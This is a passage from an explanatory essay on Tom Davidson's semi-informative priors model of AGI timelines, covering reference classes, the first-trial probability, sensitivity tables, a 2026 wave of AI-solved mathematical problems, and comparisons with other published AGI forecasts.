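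### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by looking at several reference classes, groups of past cases that might resemble AGI. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He found 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years.

All 11 projects had succeeded, and Davidson acknowledges that this biases the list. If we took the examples at face value and gave AGI an even chance within 75 years of 1956, $N$ would be 76 and the forecast for 2021–2036 would be about 10%. But suppose that for every project on the list, another equally serious one never succeeded. Then only a quarter would have succeeded within 75 years, $N$ would be 226, and the forecast would fall to about 5%. Davidson tried to allow for the missing failures in his conservative estimate,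 a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives an $N$ of 300. Nobody has counted the failures, so he had to judge how large this correction should be.

The choice matters more than anything else in the model. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a sympathetic explanation of the report, stresses that different reference classes lead to very different conclusions. Davidson agrees. He preferred values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and thought values below 1 in 3,000 or above 1 in 50 would be difficult to justify.

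| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years of 1956 | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2027–2036, if none by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Two people could therefore accept all of Davidson's mathematics and still disagree by a factor of more than twenty. The calculation keeps each person's views consistent, but it can't show whose are right.

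The date of the "first trial" is also unclear. Davidson starts in 1956, but he also considers 1945, when engineers built early digital computers, and about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. Someone might even argue that people have tried to automate work since 5000 BC. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the forecast for 2036 is 8.9% counting from 1956 but only 0.2% counting from 5000 BC. Davidson answers that an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one, because technology advanced so slowly then. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, starting in 5000 BC gives 4% to 5%.

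Taken literally, the model also makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI, when computers had less power than a modern watch. Davidson tested a version in which researchers have to solve several separate problems, so the annual chance starts very low, rises and then slowly declines. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two problems and to 6.9% with a hundred, so the unrealistic first year changes the result little. But the test suggests that the estimate depends on a guess about the chance of success over the whole century, and that the figure of 1 in 300 is only a convenient way of expressing that guess.

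A more serious problem is that the word "feasible" in the reference class's name is ambiguous. Davidson puts AGI in the class partly because most relevant experts regard it as feasible *in principle*, which means little more than physically possible. If that is enough, the class should also include fusion power and molecular manufacturing, which Hanson thought might need another one to three centuries. But if "feasible" means that a serious attempt would probably succeed, we can't put AGI in the class without first answering the question the class was supposed to help answer.

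The method also distinguishes poorly between definitions of AGI, which Davidson lists as one of its weaknesses. His judgements about past technologies are too rough to change when the definition becomes slightly easier or harder to meet. The forecast would be about the same for a machine that can do any remote job as for one that can also repair pipes.

### When a base rate breaks

Davidson also used notable mathematical conjectures as a reference class. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson considered these the best data he had, though he doubted that solving a conjecture was much like building AGI.

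At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.3 of every 100 open problems in six months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with the company's Claude models.

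The two samples differ, so we can't simply divide 32 by 0.3. AI Impacts studied conjectures that it had not explicitly selected for difficulty, while djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Even before AI, different lists gave different rates. Mathematicians resolved 13 of the about 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). That is roughly 1 in 50 a year, three times the rate Davidson used.

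A fairer comparison is between djbinder's count and earlier years on the same measure. The 32 solutions are more than mathematicians achieved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The rate in those six months was therefore at least 70 times the average for the previous 34 years.

The change was also very sudden. In August 2026, *Q* found that AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists that year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and so got results on about 9%. About 63% of the results were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. The results covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as most important, or 18%. An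 earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. These success rates, which come from one company's work in one year, range from about 6% to 45% depending on the choice of problems and the definition of success.

Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's most expensive subscription and cost, very roughly, $100 to $1,000. The rate of 1 in 170 a year applied when a few specialists worked on each conjecture as they had time. Once a company could attempt thousands of problems cheaply, there were far more attempts each year.

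Davidson's other ways of counting trials work better for this kind of change. If a trial is a 1% increase in total research, then doubling the total adds about 70 trials, whether it takes twenty years or one. A forecaster who counted AI's work as research would have expected discoveries to speed up, but would still have needed to know in advance how much useful work AI would do. That can't be inferred from the number of calendar years since 1956.

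The rates changed in some fields but not others. According to *Q*, developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. But the chess program Stockfish and public methods for several other optimisation problems were improving no faster than before. The difference might reflect how much people had spent on using AI in each field, or how willing companies were to publish what they found. So the wave of solved problems doesn't show that progress towards AGI has sped up by a similar factor, though it does show that a rate based on decades of good data can become useless within months.

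### What the person in isolation doesn't know

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do, how they work and how fast they are improving, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust for that evidence. In 2021 he thought the evidence would lower forecasts for the next few years, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his combined estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

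Today the same omission makes the estimate too low, because the model treats a year in which researchers nearly succeed exactly like a year in which they achieve nothing. The person in isolation counts the years from 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, which reduce the annual chance of AGI very slightly. Over the same years, everyone else saw AI go from struggling with arithmetic to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

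Someone who starts from a 2.6% chance of AGI in 2027–2036 has odds of about 1 to 37. To reach an even chance, they would have to think that AI's progress so far is about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Starting from Davidson's 4.6%, the ratio would have to be about 21. Ratios of that size are not absurd, given how broad the progress has been, but they are hard to defend for someone who thinks AI could have become this good at checkable tasks even if good judgement were still many decades away.

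Most published forecasts now put AGI much earlier than Davidson's does. His combined estimate, as reported by Epoch AI, is a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044, with a median date after 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. Some forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates for questions with fixed criteria had moved from about 50 years away to about five.

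| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's combined model | 2021 | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | October 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Prediction markets and computing-power models | Early 2026 | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Some AI company leaders and other forecasters | Early 2026 | Within one to four years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April and May 2026 | Roughly 40% by 2050, 80% before 2100 |

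Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the spread in forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

The forecasts in the table are also older than the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Some forecasters may since have moved to earlier dates, while others may have expected such results and kept the dates they had. It is hard to choose between them based on their past records, because few forecasts about AGI can be checked yet.
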